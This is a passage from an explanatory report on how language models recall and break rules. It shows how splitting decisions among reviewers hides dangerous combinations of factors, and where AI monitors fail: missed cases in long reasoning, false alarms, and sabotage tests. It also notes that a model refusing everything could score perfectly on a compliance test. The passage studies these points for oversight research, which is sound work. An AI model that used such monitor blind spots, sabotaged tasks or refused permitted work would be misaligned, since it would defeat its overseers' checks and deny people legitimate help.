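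These figures are calculations, not measurements of how well models follow rules. Ravulapalli and Chadha asked for only one value in each trial, so they could not see which errors happened together. In the medical study that checked ten conditions for each trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were close to what independent errors would produce, but that was one model on one task.

A model can also recall a rule and break it. Ravulapalli and Chadha separate the two with this equation:

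violation rate = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀

Here r is how often the model recalls all the rules it needs, e₁ is how often it breaks a rule when it has recalled them all, and e₀ is how often it breaks one when it hasn't. If r is 60%, e₁ is 5% and e₀ is 30%, the overall violation rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. A second model that always recalled the rules but broke them 15% of the time would have the same overall rate.

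If a reminder of the rules raised the first model's recall to 90% and left the other two rates unchanged, its violation rate would fall to 7.5%. Better recall could not reduce the second model's violations. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest testing the effect of reminders by adding them to randomly selected tasks, then scoring recall and actions separately. The tests should include permitted requests, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

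A recall test cannot show whether safety training has worked, because it contains no rules for the model to break. Four versions of the OLMo 2 model, from successive stages of training, all first fell below half of their retained performance at 16 pairs, but the later stages may still have changed the model's behaviour.

### When splitting a decision hides the problem

Checking rules one at a time can stop a model from forgetting them. People can relate only about four variables at once, so splitting up a decision can also help a person who has to review more than that. But if the variables interact, each part may look fine even when the decision as a whole is wrong.

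Suppose an AI system recommends a high dose of a drug for a patient who has weak kidneys and takes a certain other medicine. Any two of these factors are safe together, but all three are dangerous. One reviewer checks the dose against the kidneys, a second checks the dose against the other medicine, and a third checks the kidneys against the other medicine. Each correctly finds their pair safe, so all three approve a dangerous dose.

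The reviewers could have caught the problem by passing on facts instead of verdicts. The first would report a high dose and weak kidneys, and the second would only have to check for the other medicine. A checklist can work this way for any number of conditions, but its author has to know in advance which conditions interact. If nobody has worked that out, someone has to consider the variables together to find out.

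Combining variables into a single risk score has a similar drawback. A reviewer can easily compare the score with a safety threshold, but cannot tell from the score alone whether it accounts for how the dose affects people with weak kidneys.

Poor reviewers can also look very reliable. If all eight combinations of the three conditions were equally common, reviewers who checked only pairs would judge seven of them correctly. With five conditions that were dangerous only when all five were present, they would judge 31 of the 32 combinations correctly, or 97%, and would always miss the dangerous one. A test of reviewers therefore needs enough cases in which only the full combination makes the decision wrong.

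The human limit comes from experiments on statistical interactions, so it is only an inference that reviewers of AI decisions would have the same trouble. They may have more time, notes, software and familiar categories, which make complex decisions easier, but they may also be tired or in a hurry. The academics in the 2005 experiment became less confident as the problems got harder, so reviewers might sometimes notice that a decision is beyond them, though they may not if they have simplified the problem without realizing it.

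Written reasoning does not fully solve this problem. It may break a decision into steps that each relate two or three variables, which a person can check. But a reviewer can confirm every step and still miss a variable that the model left out. An explanation of the drug recommendation might correctly say that the dose is safe for patients with weak kidneys and safe with the other medicine. Both statements would be true of patients with only one of those risks, but the dose could still be unsafe for a patient with both.

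Monitor models have limits too, though there is no reason to assume that they can also handle only about four variables. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when they had more reasoning to read. But OpenAI traced two missed cases to long reasoning that confused the monitor about which actions needed approval and about the order of events, such as whether approval came before the model ran code. The monitor also raised false alarms about shortcuts that a model had tried and then undone. These mistakes resemble the binding and updating errors in memory tests, but OpenAI did not test whether they have the same cause. In separate sabotage tests, monitors that could see the model's actions did significantly better than those that saw only its reasoning.

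Using both a person and a model helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of bad decisions, together they could miss between 0% and 10%, and would miss 1% if their errors were independent. The figure would be closer to 10% if both tended to overlook the same complicated interactions. Wang and colleagues found that three monitor models agreed unanimously on over 90% of the logic answers they compared, but this doesn't show whether the models make different mistakes, since they can also agree when they make the same one.

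Researchers could give people and monitor models the same AI decisions to review, with three, four or five interacting factors. They would need to balance the amount of reading, as in the cake problems. They could then see whether accuracy falls as factors are added, and how often people and models miss the same dangerous combination.
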